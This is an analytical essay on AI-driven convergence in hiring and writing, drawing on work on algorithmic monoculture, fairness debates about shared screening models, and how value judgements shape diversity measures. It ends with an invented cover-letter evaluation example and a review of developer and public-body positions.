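*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that AI judges also broadly agree on which models' cover letters they prefer, whatever the candidate's quality. Eleven models wrote letters and nine judged them. Letters from models run locally did worse, and models that both wrote and judged tended to favour their own letters. An applicant who used the wrong assistant could therefore face a penalty at many employers. The size of the penalty differed considerably between judges, so an employer can reduce it by choosing its screening model carefully.

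### A more accurate model and worse hires

One value behind the worry is efficiency, meaning that jobs should go to the people who will do them best. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared model can fail by this standard even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement.

In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own imperfect judgement or use a shared, more accurate ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

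The firm that hires first wants the most accurate ranking. The second firm does better on average with its own ranking than with the first firm's, if the two are equally accurate. If it uses the same ranking, the top applicant has already been hired and it must take the second. If it makes its own, its first choice may be the person already hired, in which case it takes its second choice and does no worse on average. Otherwise its first choice is still available, and a first choice is on average better than a second choice.

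If the shared ranking becomes slightly more accurate, enough to outweigh that disadvantage, each firm will use it whatever the other does. But a firm that picks more accurately leaves weaker candidates for its rival, so when both use the shared ranking, both can end up with worse hires than if they had relied on their own judgement.

Suppose three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0 points to either firm. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57 percent of the time, and the shared ranking does so 60 percent of the time. The table gives the average worth of a firm's hire, assuming that each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.5 for a firm's own ranking and by 0.46 for the shared one.

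| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the shared ranking | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the shared ranking whichever ranking the other uses, so both adopt it and get 61.8 each, when they could have had 62.1 each if neither had. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

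The loss here is about half a percent, and it disappears when the shared ranking puts the best candidate first more than about 60.5 percent of the time. The theorem proves that such losses are possible, but later work suggests they are usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a similar market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare doesn't seem grave. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms act strategically on the shared score instead of following its recommendation.

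Applicants may benefit when employers share a screening model. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023) shows that a shared algorithm selects weaker applicants but raises applicants' average welfare, because those it favours get several offers and can choose among them. In a simulation of such a market by Kim, Garg and colleagues, applicants who found work did best when all firms used one model. Firms did best when they used the newest models from different companies. Those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen ones did, but their greater accuracy made up for it.

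Raghavan has since defended shared algorithms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, written with the philosopher Brian Hedden. They think the most compelling objection is that sharing an algorithm can keep firms from learning. If every firm underestimates the same kind of applicant, nobody hires one and discovers the mistake. In their simulations, firms with separate estimates made better hires over time than firms that shared one equally good estimate. Firms that pooled all the separate estimates into one did better still, so the problem was how little information the shared estimate contained. But pooling may be impractical, because collecting every hiring manager's opinion would defeat much of the purpose of using an algorithm.

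### Being shut out everywhere

The average quality of hires doesn't measure what happens to the people left without jobs. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a law professor, made a leading argument on their behalf in "The Algorithmic Leviathan" (2022). They accept that an employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish but doesn't wrong the other applicants, because applicants have no general right to be judged efficiently. (Racial discrimination does wrong applicants, for other reasons.) But when many employers or lenders use the same rule, an applicant who fails it loses access to a whole area of life, such as work or credit, and Creel and Hellman argue that a harm that large needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has no justification, and even a rule that helps employers may not be useful enough to justify the harm.

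Hedden and Raghavan answer that a shared model doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 80 jobs, 20 will go without one however employers choose. With three candidates, two firms and every ranking equally likely, a given candidate goes without a job in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, a third either way. If the ten employers in the opening example decide independently, they may pass nearly everyone at screening, but they won't necessarily hire nearly everyone.

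This is a strong reply to the claim that shared models exclude more people, but a shared model could still exclude the same people for longer. Suppose 20 of the 100 go without work each year. If chance decides who, only about 1 person in 3,000 will go without work for five years in a row. If a fixed ranking decides, the same 20 people will go without work every year. Both cases add up to 100 years without work over the five years, so the fixed ranking is worse only if five years out of work do more than five times the damage of one. This premise is similar to the one about a hundred programs failing at once. It is plausible here because Bommasani, Bana and colleagues cite research that long unemployment can use up people's savings, damage their health and lead some to stop looking for work.

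Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will change its ranking when people gain experience or credentials. That helps an applicant whom the model marked down for a missing certificate, but not one whom it marked down for her age. Tomlinson would call a widespread age bias "uniform badness", since the bias would be wrong even at a single firm. But a bias is harder to escape when every firm shares it. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues cite a study of large American employers in which 21 percent of firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias in interview decisions. An applicant who met bias at one firm could often find less of it at another, but not if they all used the same biased model.

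### When the model is right

The complaint about being shut out is weakest when the model has judged the applicant correctly. Every hospital can refuse to let an unlicensed surgeon operate without wronging him. Careful hospitals would turn him away even without a shared model, so the model isn't the cause of his exclusion. If he is owed anything, it is help with training or income.

It is harder to say what an applicant is owed when she ranks 81st for 80 jobs. The model may be right that she is slightly weaker than the person in 80th place, but she gets nothing. The philosopher John Broome argued that when people have unequal claims to something that can't be divided, fairness requires giving each person a chance in proportion to their claim. Hedden and Raghavan doubt this, since fairness may require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They add that using separate models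 might not come closer to Broome's ideal. If fairness required giving the stronger of two applicants a 90 percent chance, always hiring her would be closer to that than tossing a coin.

Employers lose almost nothing, however, by using a lottery to choose between applicants as close as the 80th and 81st. Creel and Hellman similarly propose that an employer keep several models that are about equally accurate and pick one at random for each decision. The 81st applicant would then sometimes succeed, while the unlicensed surgeon would still fail every time if all the models checked for a licence.

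### Second chances by luck

Before employers shared models, a good applicant whom one manager misjudged might still be judged correctly by the next. Suppose 1,000 people, 800 of them qualified, apply to ten employers. Suppose also that each human manager independently has a 20 percent chance of misjudging any applicant, while a shared model misjudges 5 percent of applicants.

| | Ten inconsistent managers | One shared model |
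|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants rejected by all ten | about 0 of 800 | 40 of 800 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted by at least one | about 179 of 200 | 10 of 200 |

The model makes a quarter as many mistakes as the managers, but every employer using it rejects the same 40 qualified applicants. Because the managers were inconsistent, those 40 people were accepted somewhere, but so were most of the unqualified applicants. If jobs are scarce, some of the unqualified would take places from better applicants.

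The 179 have no good complaint about losing the benefit of managers' mistakes, since it would be odd to claim a right to them. The 40 have a better complaint, because the managers' inconsistency gave qualified people another chance after a wrong rejection, and the shared model removed it. Nobody designed that inconsistency as a safeguard, but letting applicants appeal to a person who looks at the application afresh could restore its protection without letting most of the unqualified through. Few people may appeal, though, because an applicant who gets ten rejections can't tell that they all came from the same model.

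The table also makes the managers look better than they are, because their mistakes were never fully independent. Hedden and Raghavan cite research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate those with a non-native accent. A qualified applicant with a strong accent may have been underrated in much the same way at every interview. For her, a shared model that reads only a written application could be an improvement.

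Random hiring also favours people who can send more applications. In the simulations by Kim, Garg and colleagues, someone who sent 30 applications instead of one was about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when all firms used the same model. An applicant with free evenings and a good internet connection therefore loses much of this advantage under a shared model, while one who works nights and can manage only three applications may do better than before, unless she is one of the 40.

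## How much judgement goes into measuring convergence

Two people can agree that a shared hiring model keeps rejecting the same people and still disagree about whether that is unfair. People can disagree in the same way about the other six cases. The verdicts in the table come from the researchers or from people who discuss their results, and the last column gives a premise that each verdict depends on.

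| Case | What converged | Baseline | Verdict offered | Value premise it needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories written with AI ideas | Content of the stories | Writers without AI ideas | Good for each writer, bad for the whole collection | Readers and later writers lose when stories vary less |
| Indians and Americans using autocomplete | Texts within and between the countries | Writers in both countries without autocomplete | Bad for Indian culture | Cultural difference is good in itself, or one group should not bear most of the change |
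| Texts rewritten by models | Complexity of style, and clues to the author | The same texts before rewriting | Both harmful and protective | The clues do more good in a doctor's hands than harm in a profiler's, or the reverse |
| Many models, one question | Answers to the same question | Answers to unrelated questions, later answers with different ideas | A danger to human thought | People are better off seeing many ideas than the most popular one |
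| Contest programs | Wording and routine choices, probably not method | Programs submitted before ChatGPT | Harmless or useful, but risky if a flaw spreads | Saving effort is good, and many failures at once are worse than the same number spread out |
| Essays on money and happiness | Position taken, with more neutral essays | People who wrote alone | The essays misrepresent their writers | An essay should express what its writer believes |
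| Applicants screened by one vendor | Rejections of the same people | Employers deciding independently | Unfair to people shut out | Shutting someone out everywhere needs a justification |

Nobody could work out the last column from the second and third, so Tomlinson's two questions seem clearly separate so far. But researchers had to make decisions to fill in the second and third columns, and some of those look like value judgements too.

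### Which differences count

Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity means nothing until someone specifies which differences matter. "Man bites dog" and "Dog bites man" use the same words but mean very different things, so whether they count as alike depends on whether the reader is comparing words or meanings. Rios-Sialer therefore wants users, evaluators and the communities a model affects to choose which differences matter and how to score them.

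In the paper's example, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote 201 short love stories about a nurse, and three other models scored each story on four features.

| Feature | Average score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| The nurse is a woman | 0.726 |
| The nurse is a man | 0.017 |
| The couple are of different sexes | 0.990 |
| The couple are of the same sex | 0.000 |

Rios-Sialer proposes summarising such scores with the effective number, the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues applied to metaphors. For the same stories, using all four features gives 2.07, using only the nurse's gender gives 1.1, and using only the couple gives 1. The 2.07 doesn't mean that Claude wrote two kinds of story, because the two common features mostly occur together. The nurse was almost always called Sarah, but none of the four scores measures names, so two hundred different names would have left every number unchanged.

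Rios-Sialer chose these features out of concern for people models tend to leave out. A novelist might instead have scored the plots, and a nurses' union might have scored how the stories portrayed nursing.

There is a good argument for letting affected people choose which features to measure, because they often know about differences that a researcher would miss, such as those between Indian regions. But they also disagree. One Indian writer may want her regional recipes to count, while another would rather nobody could tell where she comes from. Someone also has to decide how to combine the scores. Rios-Sialer's measure of how far a story departs from the model's usual output weights every feature equally, so a community that listed three features about gender and one about class would make gender count three times as much, perhaps without meaning to.

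### Which baseline is fair

A footnote in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a guide to generative AI from the US government's standards agency, explains that calling something a harm assumes that it makes things worse than some baseline. When the harm is a gap between groups, people may disagree about which baseline is right. NIST's examples compare people's situation with what it would have been without an AI system. In hiring, that would mean a comparison with the human managers who screened applicants before, but the pymetrics study used independent decisions as its baseline.

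Suppose two employers share a model, each rejects 20 percent of applicants, and 10 percent of applicants are rejected by both. If the decisions were independent, 4 percent would be rejected by both. Suppose also that 5 percent of applicants lack a licence the job legally requires, and another 3 percent have a long gap in their employment history. Some people think such a gap is a fair reason for rejection, and others don't. The expected figures below assume that both employers reject everyone with a fair reason against them and decide independently about everyone else.

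| What counts as a fair reason | Expected to fail at both | Excess in the actual 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.0% | 6.0 points |
| Missing licence | 7.4% | 2.6 points |
| Missing licence or employment gap | 9.6% | 0.4 points |

Someone who accepts employment gaps as a reason will conclude that the shared model adds almost nothing, while someone who thinks counting gaps punishes people for raising children or being ill will find an excess six times as large. Evidence about whether people with gaps do the job worse would help but might not settle the disagreement, because a person can think a rule unfair even when it predicts performance.

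### What size matters

Interpreting the size of an effect also takes judgement. A statistical test can show that the small shift in Doshi and Hauser's stories is unlikely to be due to chance, but whether the shift is worth worrying about depends on what readers lose by it.

Values can also affect how much evidence people ask for. Anna Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* describes an argument for this that goes back to Richard Rudner in the 1950s. If a drug may cause heart attacks, fairly weak evidence can be enough to act on, because missing a real danger would do so much harm. The same reasoning applies to Burtch's contest programs, whose methods seemed to converge slightly, though the change could be due to chance. A hospital group worried about many systems failing together might treat that as a warning, while a company deciding whether to give up its coding assistant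 would reasonably want more evidence, even if both agreed on the estimate and its margin of error.

### Definitions with a verdict built in

In *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues (2025) study AI supply chains, the networks of companies that provide the data, models and tools behind a product. They define homogenization as convergence on a narrower range of possibilities "to the detriment of innovative competition and resilience". On this definition, homogenization is always harmful. If every company adopted the same well-tested encryption software and became harder to attack, that would be convergence but not homogenization. An evaluator would have to prove harm before calling a case of convergence homogenization. The claim that homogenization does harm would then be true by definition, so nobody could discover or refute it.

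One of the twelve risks in the NIST guide is "Harmful Bias or Homogenization". It is unclear whether "harmful" applies to both nouns. The definition refers to "undesired homogeneity" that skews a model's output, and a later passage describes output that is "overly uniform". This definition is better than the supply-chain one because it allows for uniformity that people want. But it doesn't specify whose wishes count or how much uniformity is too much, so two auditors could disagree about whether the same output shows the risk.

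Ghafouri's *A Theory of Information, Variation, and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) openly builds a value judgement into its concept of variance. Variance here means the range of perspectives, styles and ways of framing problems in circulation, and the paper calls it "not merely a descriptive property of information, but a normative one". It treats any loss of variance as bad, even when the loss comes with gains in efficiency. Ghafouri's main reason is that varied ideas make a community more adaptable and more likely to find unexpected solutions. Researchers can test these claims about consequences, and might find that some losses of variance do no harm.

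Ghafouri also argues that the same convergence can be useful. When AI restates specialised knowledge in a standard form, each field becomes more uniform, but outsiders can understand it and combine it with what they know. An engineer who can't follow a biology paper may get an idea from a plain summary of it. Overall variety could therefore rise even as variety within each field falls. Ghafouri expects this only if people question and rework what AI gives them. The argument is theoretical, but it shows that calling variance normative does not settle whether a particular fall in it is bad.

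### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call an idea that combines description with evaluation a "thick concept", a term Bernard Williams introduced in 1985, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*. Cruelty, courage and selfishness are standard examples. To call a man selfish is to say that he put himself before others and to criticise him for it. "Bad" is a thin concept, because it criticises him without describing much.

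Williams and Hilary Putnam thought that the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can't be separated. An argument from John McDowell supports them. An outsider who can't enter into the sexual morality behind the word "lewd" could memorise a list of things that people call lewd, but he would struggle to predict the next one, because a description without the disapproval doesn't capture what those things have in common.

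Critics use "flattening" for the loss of differences they think worth preserving, so you couldn't predict from similarity scores alone when they would use the word. For example, correcting the spelling in thirty essays makes them more alike, but few people would call that flattening.

However, a person can accept a description and refuse the loaded word. Someone who rejects the old sexual morality can agree that an act is an overt sexual display without calling it lewd. Similarly, a manager can agree that the average similarity of his staff's emails has risen from 0.4 to 0.6 and still deny that anything valuable has been lost, since the formula for average similarity doesn't measure what was worth keeping. So even if Putnam was right about cruelty, an evaluator can report the score without calling the change "flattening".

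### Mixed claims

Alexandrova thinks that some sciences shouldn't try to avoid such words. She calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one thing in it depends on a moral, practical, political or aesthetic judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is an example. Psychologists define well-being as a favourable balance of pleasant over unpleasant feelings, as satisfaction with one's life, or as functioning well, and choosing among these definitions requires a judgement about what is good for people.

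The choice of measure also limits what researchers can find. A life satisfaction questionnaire can't identify someone who complains constantly but is doing well, and Rios-Sialer's four scores couldn't detect that so many nurses were called Sarah. "AI makes stories less diverse" is a mixed claim if "diverse" means different in ways that matter to readers.

Alexandrova warns of two dangers. Imposition means using a definition that the people under study have good reason to reject. A researcher would risk this by counting every Diwali essay that leaves out the goddess Laxmi as a cultural loss. Inattention means making a value judgement without noticing. She reports that a British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!" Assuming that diversity simply means an embedding score would be a similar mistake.

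One remedy, which Alexandrova attributes to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to make the finding conditional on the definition. A researcher can write that if diversity means the average distance between embeddings, then AI ideas made the stories less diverse. People who dislike the definition can still accept that sentence. Alexandrova objects that someone must still choose the definition. Members of a single community disagree about it, and researchers can't test every proposed definition. She also doesn't want to leave the choice to philosophers, because value questions come up throughout a study and researchers learn about values from the facts. For example, developmental psychologists came to regard attachment as crucial to children's well-being partly because they knew how growing up in institutions affected orphans.

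Peters (2020) replies in *Values in science* that researchers can adopt the definition most people in a community hold, or report how many people hold each one. They can also pick a definition because nobody has tested it yet, which requires only a wish to explore the subject thoroughly. Whoever makes the choice can consult the researchers to draw on their knowledge. Once the definition is explicit, others can test the claim without endorsing the values behind that definition.

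Peters seems right that the condition protects the result, and Alexandrova seems right that someone's values still influence which result gets published. But a journalist who reports the finding about stories will probably leave out the condition, and readers will then supply their own idea of diversity.

### Weber's distinction

The sociologist Max Weber dealt with much of this by the early twentieth century. In an essay in *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, he used "value-judgements" to mean practical evaluations of things as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. Hammersley (2017), in *On the Role of Values in Social Research*, explains that Weber separated such judgements from value-relevance. Social scientists can't study everything, so they choose questions that matter from some practical point of view. They should then try to find the true answer without letting their wishes distort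 it.

Hammersley's example is poverty. People with opposed politics may all want to know how much poverty there is and why it has changed, and they can accept the same figures. But none of them can derive a policy from the figures without a principle about what is good or just. Value-neutrality in this sense doesn't mean that researchers have no values, or that their findings will help every political side equally.

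Convergence is value-relevant in the same way. Researchers choose to compare how Indians and Americans address their bosses in emails because this matters to somebody, but that interest doesn't determine how similar the emails turn out to be. Alexandrova proposes a compatible rule for mixed claims, that once researchers have settled the measures, the methods and the evidence they require, moral and political values should play no further part in whether they accept the claim. A researcher who disliked AI and tried one embedding model after another until the texts seemed to converge would break this rule.

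Many choices of method also don't depend on whether the researcher approves of convergence. Anyone comparing comments over time should correct for comment length, as Liu and Shu did, whether or not they hope to find convergence.

### Would someone who welcomes convergence accept the number?

Weber's distinction suggests a test for each case. If someone who welcomes the convergence and someone who regrets it can accept the same measurement, then values influenced which question was asked but did not determine the answer.

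Most of the seven cases pass. An editor who wants a predictable series of adventure books can accept that the stories moved toward the centre. A multinational that wants all its staff to write alike can accept the measured rise in similarity between Indian and American texts. A doctor and a privacy campaigner can agree on how much a rewritten text reveals about its author. Schaeffer and colleagues' criticism of the baseline for models' answers didn't depend on liking variety.

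The wording of a finding is often open to dispute even when the number is not. The multinational would not accept the value judgement in "diminish cultural nuances", a phrase from the title of the autocomplete study. The problem with "distort", in the title of the study of essays on money and happiness, is a missing fact. The word implies that the essays depart from what their writers thought, which the study didn't measure.

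Hiring only partly passes this test. An employer and a rejected applicant could accept every row of the table about the two employers, because each row lists the reasons counted as fair, but they couldn't agree on which row gives the effect of the shared model. Anyone who publishes a single figure for that effect takes a side on whether an employment gap is a fair reason to reject someone.

### A choice made openly

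In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) make their value choices easy to find. They sort requests to a language model into eight types and specify what should vary in the answers to each. Six of them are shown here.

| Request | What should vary |
|---|---|
| What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | Nothing |
| Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Which correct answer the model gives |
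| How many divisors does 196 have? | The method, but not the answer |
| Why is Isaac Newton famous? | The factual perspective |
| Tell me a riddle. | The creative elements |
| What is a good Mother's Day gift? | The views or perspectives |

A model should give the same answer every time it is asked how many divisors a particular number has, but it should not tell the same riddle every time. Jain and colleagues use a list of request types to increase variety only where they want it. A model first identifies the type of request and then receives instructions for that type, such as solving a maths problem by a different method or changing a story's genre and point of view. A general instruction to be diverse might lead the model to change historical facts.

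The researchers checked the definitions by showing 105 pairs of answers to 22 people. Half of them decided for themselves whether two answers were meaningfully different, and half followed the definition for that type of request. The two groups' majority judgements correlated at 0.90, so the definitions match the differences people notice, at least in a small group. The researchers didn't ask the participants whether they wanted those differences, so the decision that riddles should vary and sums should not is the researchers' own judgement.

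Few people will dispute that a sum should get the same answer every time. But a teacher preparing a class for an exam may also want the same account of Newton every time, and a child learning English who asks for one Spanish-speaking country may be better off hearing "Spain" than "Equatorial Guinea". Someone who objects on either ground can change that row and keep the rest. Scoring every type of request with the same embedding measure is also a judgement, because it assumes that the same kinds of difference matter in a sum and in a story, but a reader would need to know how embeddings work to object to it.

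People agreed least about creative writing. Their judgements matched 99 percent of the time on questions whose answers anyone can check, but 74 percent of the time on requests such as the riddle. An evaluator who measures whether stories are converging therefore can't assume that readers would agree on which differences count.

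## How an evaluator can report the fact and the verdict separately

Evaluators can't avoid every value judgement, but they can put their judgements where readers will find them. One way is to write up a study of convergence in seven parts, in this order:

1. Name the people, the thing compared and the dimension on which it may have converged.
2. Choose a baseline that matches the task.
3. Report the size of the change, its uncertainty, its direction and who moved.
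4. Say whether the data are models' output, users' work or users' beliefs.
5. State the value premise and whose interest it serves.
6. Give separate evidence that the harm or benefit occurs.
7. State the verdict, who set the threshold for it, and when.

A reader can accept the first four parts and reject the last three without contradiction. The evaluator can also repeat the last three for each person affected.

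The thresholds come last in the write-up, but the evaluator should ask for them before anyone sees the results. Once people know that a score rose by 0.09, they can set the limit at 0.08 to call the rise alarming or at 0.10 to dismiss it.

An evaluator could also stop after part four and leave the verdict to others. That may suit an academic paper, but an employer or school that paid for the study has a decision to make. The first person to summarise a finding without a verdict also tends to add one.

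### Cover letters from 1,000 applicants

The numbers in this example are invented. A job site wants to know whether its writing assistant makes cover letters more alike. It recruits 1,000 users, of whom 800 grew up speaking English and 200 learned it later, and asks them all to apply for the same job as a bicycle mechanic at a large chain of shops. It gives the assistant to a random half of each group. The mean pairwise similarity of the letters is 0.42 without the assistant and 0.51 with it. Letters for unrelated jobs, such as nursing and truck driving, score 0.10.

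Applicants' letters score 0.51 for similarity when written with the assistant and 0.42 without it, so the assistant adds 0.09. Unrelated letters score 0.10, but 0.32 of the 0.41 gap between them and the assisted letters comes from applying for the same job, because everyone who applies to repair bicycles mentions brakes, gears and customers. Comparing 0.51 with 0.10 would therefore wrongly suggest that AI makes the letters five times as alike. The ratio is also meaningless because another embedding model might score unrelated letters at 0.5. The 0.10 is useful only for showing where the bottom of this model's scale lies. Schaeffer and colleagues criticised the Hivemind study for a similar comparison.

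The right baseline also depends on the decision. The 0.42 baseline suits an evaluator measuring the assistant's effect on people who would otherwise write alone. A site deciding whether to remove the assistant needs a different baseline, because many users would probably go back to copying templates from career-advice pages. If letters based on templates score 0.49, removing the assistant would lower the score by only 0.02.

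When estimating the uncertainty, the evaluator has to account for the 124,750 pairs among 500 letters coming from only 500 people. A sound method is to draw 500 letters at random from each half, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference, leaving out any pair that matches a letter with its own copy. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95 percent of the results give the uncertainty range, say 0.07 to 0.11.

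To find out who moved, the evaluator splits the pairs by the writers' first language:

| Pair of letters | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Two first-language writers | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| One first-language, one second-language | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Two second-language writers | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| All pairs | 0.42 | 0.51 |

Similarity rises most among second-language writers. A similarity score between two groups doesn't show which group changed, so the evaluator also compares each group's assisted letters with the other group's unaided ones, as Agarwal and colleagues did for Indians and Americans. The two groups' unaided letters score 0.37 against each other. Assisted second-language letters score 0.46 against unaided first-language letters, while assisted first-language letters score 0.39 against unaided second-language letters. So most of the change came from second-language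 writers, whose letters became more like the ones first-language writers already wrote.

The data are users' finished letters, so they don't show what the assistant suggested before people edited it or what anyone believes. The embeddings mostly measure meaning, so a claim about wording would need a second measure. The evaluator can report the finding as "When 1,000 users of a job site applied for the same job, the assistant made their letters more alike in meaning by 0.09 (0.07 to 0.11), and second-language writers' letters shifted most."

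### Three verdicts on the same 0.09

The evaluator starts from the premise that the bicycle chain wants letters to help it pick good mechanics. The 0.09 doesn't yet show harm to that interest, because the letters may have lost only differences unrelated to repairing bicycles. To find out, the evaluator has every applicant repair a bicycle and checks how well the recruiters' ranking of the letters matches the repair scores. A correlation of 0 would mean that the letters don't help recruiters identify good mechanics, and 1 would mean that the ranking matches the repair scores perfectly.

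Suppose the correlation is 0.30 without the assistant and 0.18 with it, a drop slightly larger than chance would explain. The chain had decided beforehand that letters weren't worth reading if the correlation was below 0.25, so it judges the change to be bad. It should probably stop asking for letters and give every applicant the bicycle test instead. If the correlation had risen to 0.35, perhaps because spelling mistakes no longer distracted the recruiters, the same 0.09 change would have been good for the chain.

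A second-language applicant has a different premise, that equally good mechanics should have an equal chance whatever language they grew up with. The recruiters invite 90 people from each half:

| Invited to interview | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| First-language writers | 80 of 400 (20%) | 75 of 400 (19%) |
| Second-language writers | 10 of 100 (10%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |

She would call the convergence good, since the people whose letters changed most gained. Five first-language writers lost an interview, and whether they have a complaint depends on the repair scores. If the two groups repair bicycles equally well, the old gap came from rewarding fluent English in a job that hardly needs it.

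An increase from 10 people to 15 could easily be chance. To detect a gain of that size reliably, the evaluator would need nearly 700 second-language writers in each half. The study measured similarity much better than it measured the benefit. This is common, because every letter can be compared with hundreds of others, while each applicant gives only one result, invited or not. The evaluator should report the verdict as "good if the gain is real". Nobody asked her for a threshold beforehand, so the evaluator should add that she judged after seeing the numbers.

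The third person is an observer who values variety in how people write, whether or not anyone gains by it. She counts the fall in variety itself as the loss, so part six of her verdict is almost empty. Before the study, she said a rise of more than 0.05 would trouble her. The whole margin is above 0.05, so her verdict is "bad".

The evaluator still has to say which kind of writing she wants to stay varied. Applicants imitated each other's cover letters long before chatbots, and she may care much more about letters to friends. If she claims that the assistant will change how people write to their friends, she needs evidence for that prediction, such as the same users' private emails six months later.

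The chain and the observer agree that the change is bad, but they would want different remedies. A repair test solves the chain's problem but not the observer's. An assistant that imitated each user's style might please the observer but take away the second-language applicant's gain. Thejaswi and colleagues ask when shared AI help produces useful standardisation and when it causes an excessive loss of diversity. What counts as "useful" or "excessive" depends on which of these parties is judging, so an evaluator who publishes a single verdict should say whose interest it reflects.

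### What AI developers have written

Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a description of the values and behaviour it wants its Claude models to have, and uses it in training them. The concern about convergence appears in its passage on honesty. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of the document, point out that Claude talks with a very large number of people at once, so nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They want Claude to favour ways of helping people reason that don't lead to "a homogenization of views".

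The premise that individual users deserve respect for their independence, and that a society needs healthy ways of forming beliefs, can be used to judge whether convergence is bad, but only for views. It doesn't include a way to measure convergence or a threshold for when it becomes bad. The cover-letter study would have no bearing on it, because an applicant's letter is not an opinion.

Askell and Carlsmith accept some kinds of agreement. They allow Claude to say a claim is false, and they think it's healthy to rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia as long as people's trust depends on how reliable the source is. If a million users came to agree on the age of the Earth because Claude had explained the evidence, that would presumably be fine. An auditor checking whether Anthropic has met its aim would therefore have to find out why users agree as well as how much they agree.

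In another passage of the constitution, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and treat its answer as a policy for all of them. The example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas, and the aim is to weigh the curious majority against the few who mean harm. One can extend the exercise to cover letters. A striking first sentence helps the first applicant who uses it, but it does little for any of them once the recruiter has read it 1,000 times.

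OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) announced a version built on five values: OpenAI wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, do as little harm as possible, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. Supporting human agency means making people better able to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A model undermines human agency if it privately decides "what future society should choose", according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026).

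This is also a normative position, close to Tomlinson's. It protects each person's choice but leaves open whether it matters if the choices coincide. For example, a thousand applicants could each understand their options, choose freely and end up with the same first sentence.

The new Spec also drops most of its style rules, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz regrets the loss of guidance such as "be curious", because he doesn't think curiosity is a matter of style. Removing style rules may not make the model's prose more varied, since without written rules the model may fall back on habits it learned in training. Only a comparison of its answers before and after the change could show whether it does.

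OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that the Spec describes a target. The company usually writes it zero to three months ahead of what its models do. It also released test scenarios that check the models against the Spec section by section. The scores are descriptive, but they measure whether models do what OpenAI intends, not whether their users are becoming more alike.

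The same article contains an example of a developer welcoming convergence. One reason OpenAI gives for writing specific rules, instead of leaving everything to the model's judgement, is that specific guidance "reduces variation across similar prompts", which makes the model's behaviour easier to understand. This predictability is valuable when people ask about drug doses, but it conflicts with variety when 1,000 people ask for help with similar letters. Users can ask for a different tone, since OpenAI treats tone and style as defaults that are easy to override, but the applicants in the example cannot know that their letters resemble each other.

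In 2025 OpenAI also gathered preferences from members of the public about how models should behave and turned them into proposed changes to the Spec. It adopted some, deferred others, and set some aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. This is a sensible way to involve people outside the company in filling in part seven of a write-up. But the project concentrated on preferences that people shared, and there is no shared preference across the bicycle chain, applicant and observer examples.

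### What public bodies have written

UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, commissioned an independent expert group on AI and culture, which published its report in September 2025. *Expert report explores how AI is transforming culture*, a notice from the European museum network NEMO, says the group's recommendations are meant to ensure that AI supports cultural diversity. *UNESCO (2025) Report of the Independent Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a blog post summarising the report, lists "aesthetic homogenisation" among the structural risks the group identifies, along with biased algorithms and insecure work.

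Someone who calls an outcome a risk has already judged that it would be bad, but has said only that it might happen. NIST's category "Harmful Bias or Homogenization" works in much the same way. This is reasonable for a list of things to watch, but it is misleading to cite the list as evidence that art is already growing more alike.

UNESCO also publishes a regular monitoring report on cultural policy. The latest edition covers more than 120 countries and warns that AI could sharply reduce creators' incomes, according to UN News' *Artists face steep income decline due to AI, UNESCO finds* (2026). Lost income is the kind of evidence that part six needs, because it shows that identifiable people are worse off. But this harm is separate from convergence, since illustrators could lose half their income while pictures stayed as varied as ever, or keep all of it while every client asked for the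 same look.

### Precise numbers from millions of users

Developers can study far more people than most researchers can by using telemetry, the records that software sends back to its maker. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of people. In the cover-letter study, 500 people in each half gave a margin of about 0.02 either way. With 5 million in each half, it would be 100 times smaller, about 0.0002. A rise in similarity of 0.001 would then be clearly distinguishable from chance, although no recruiter could notice it.

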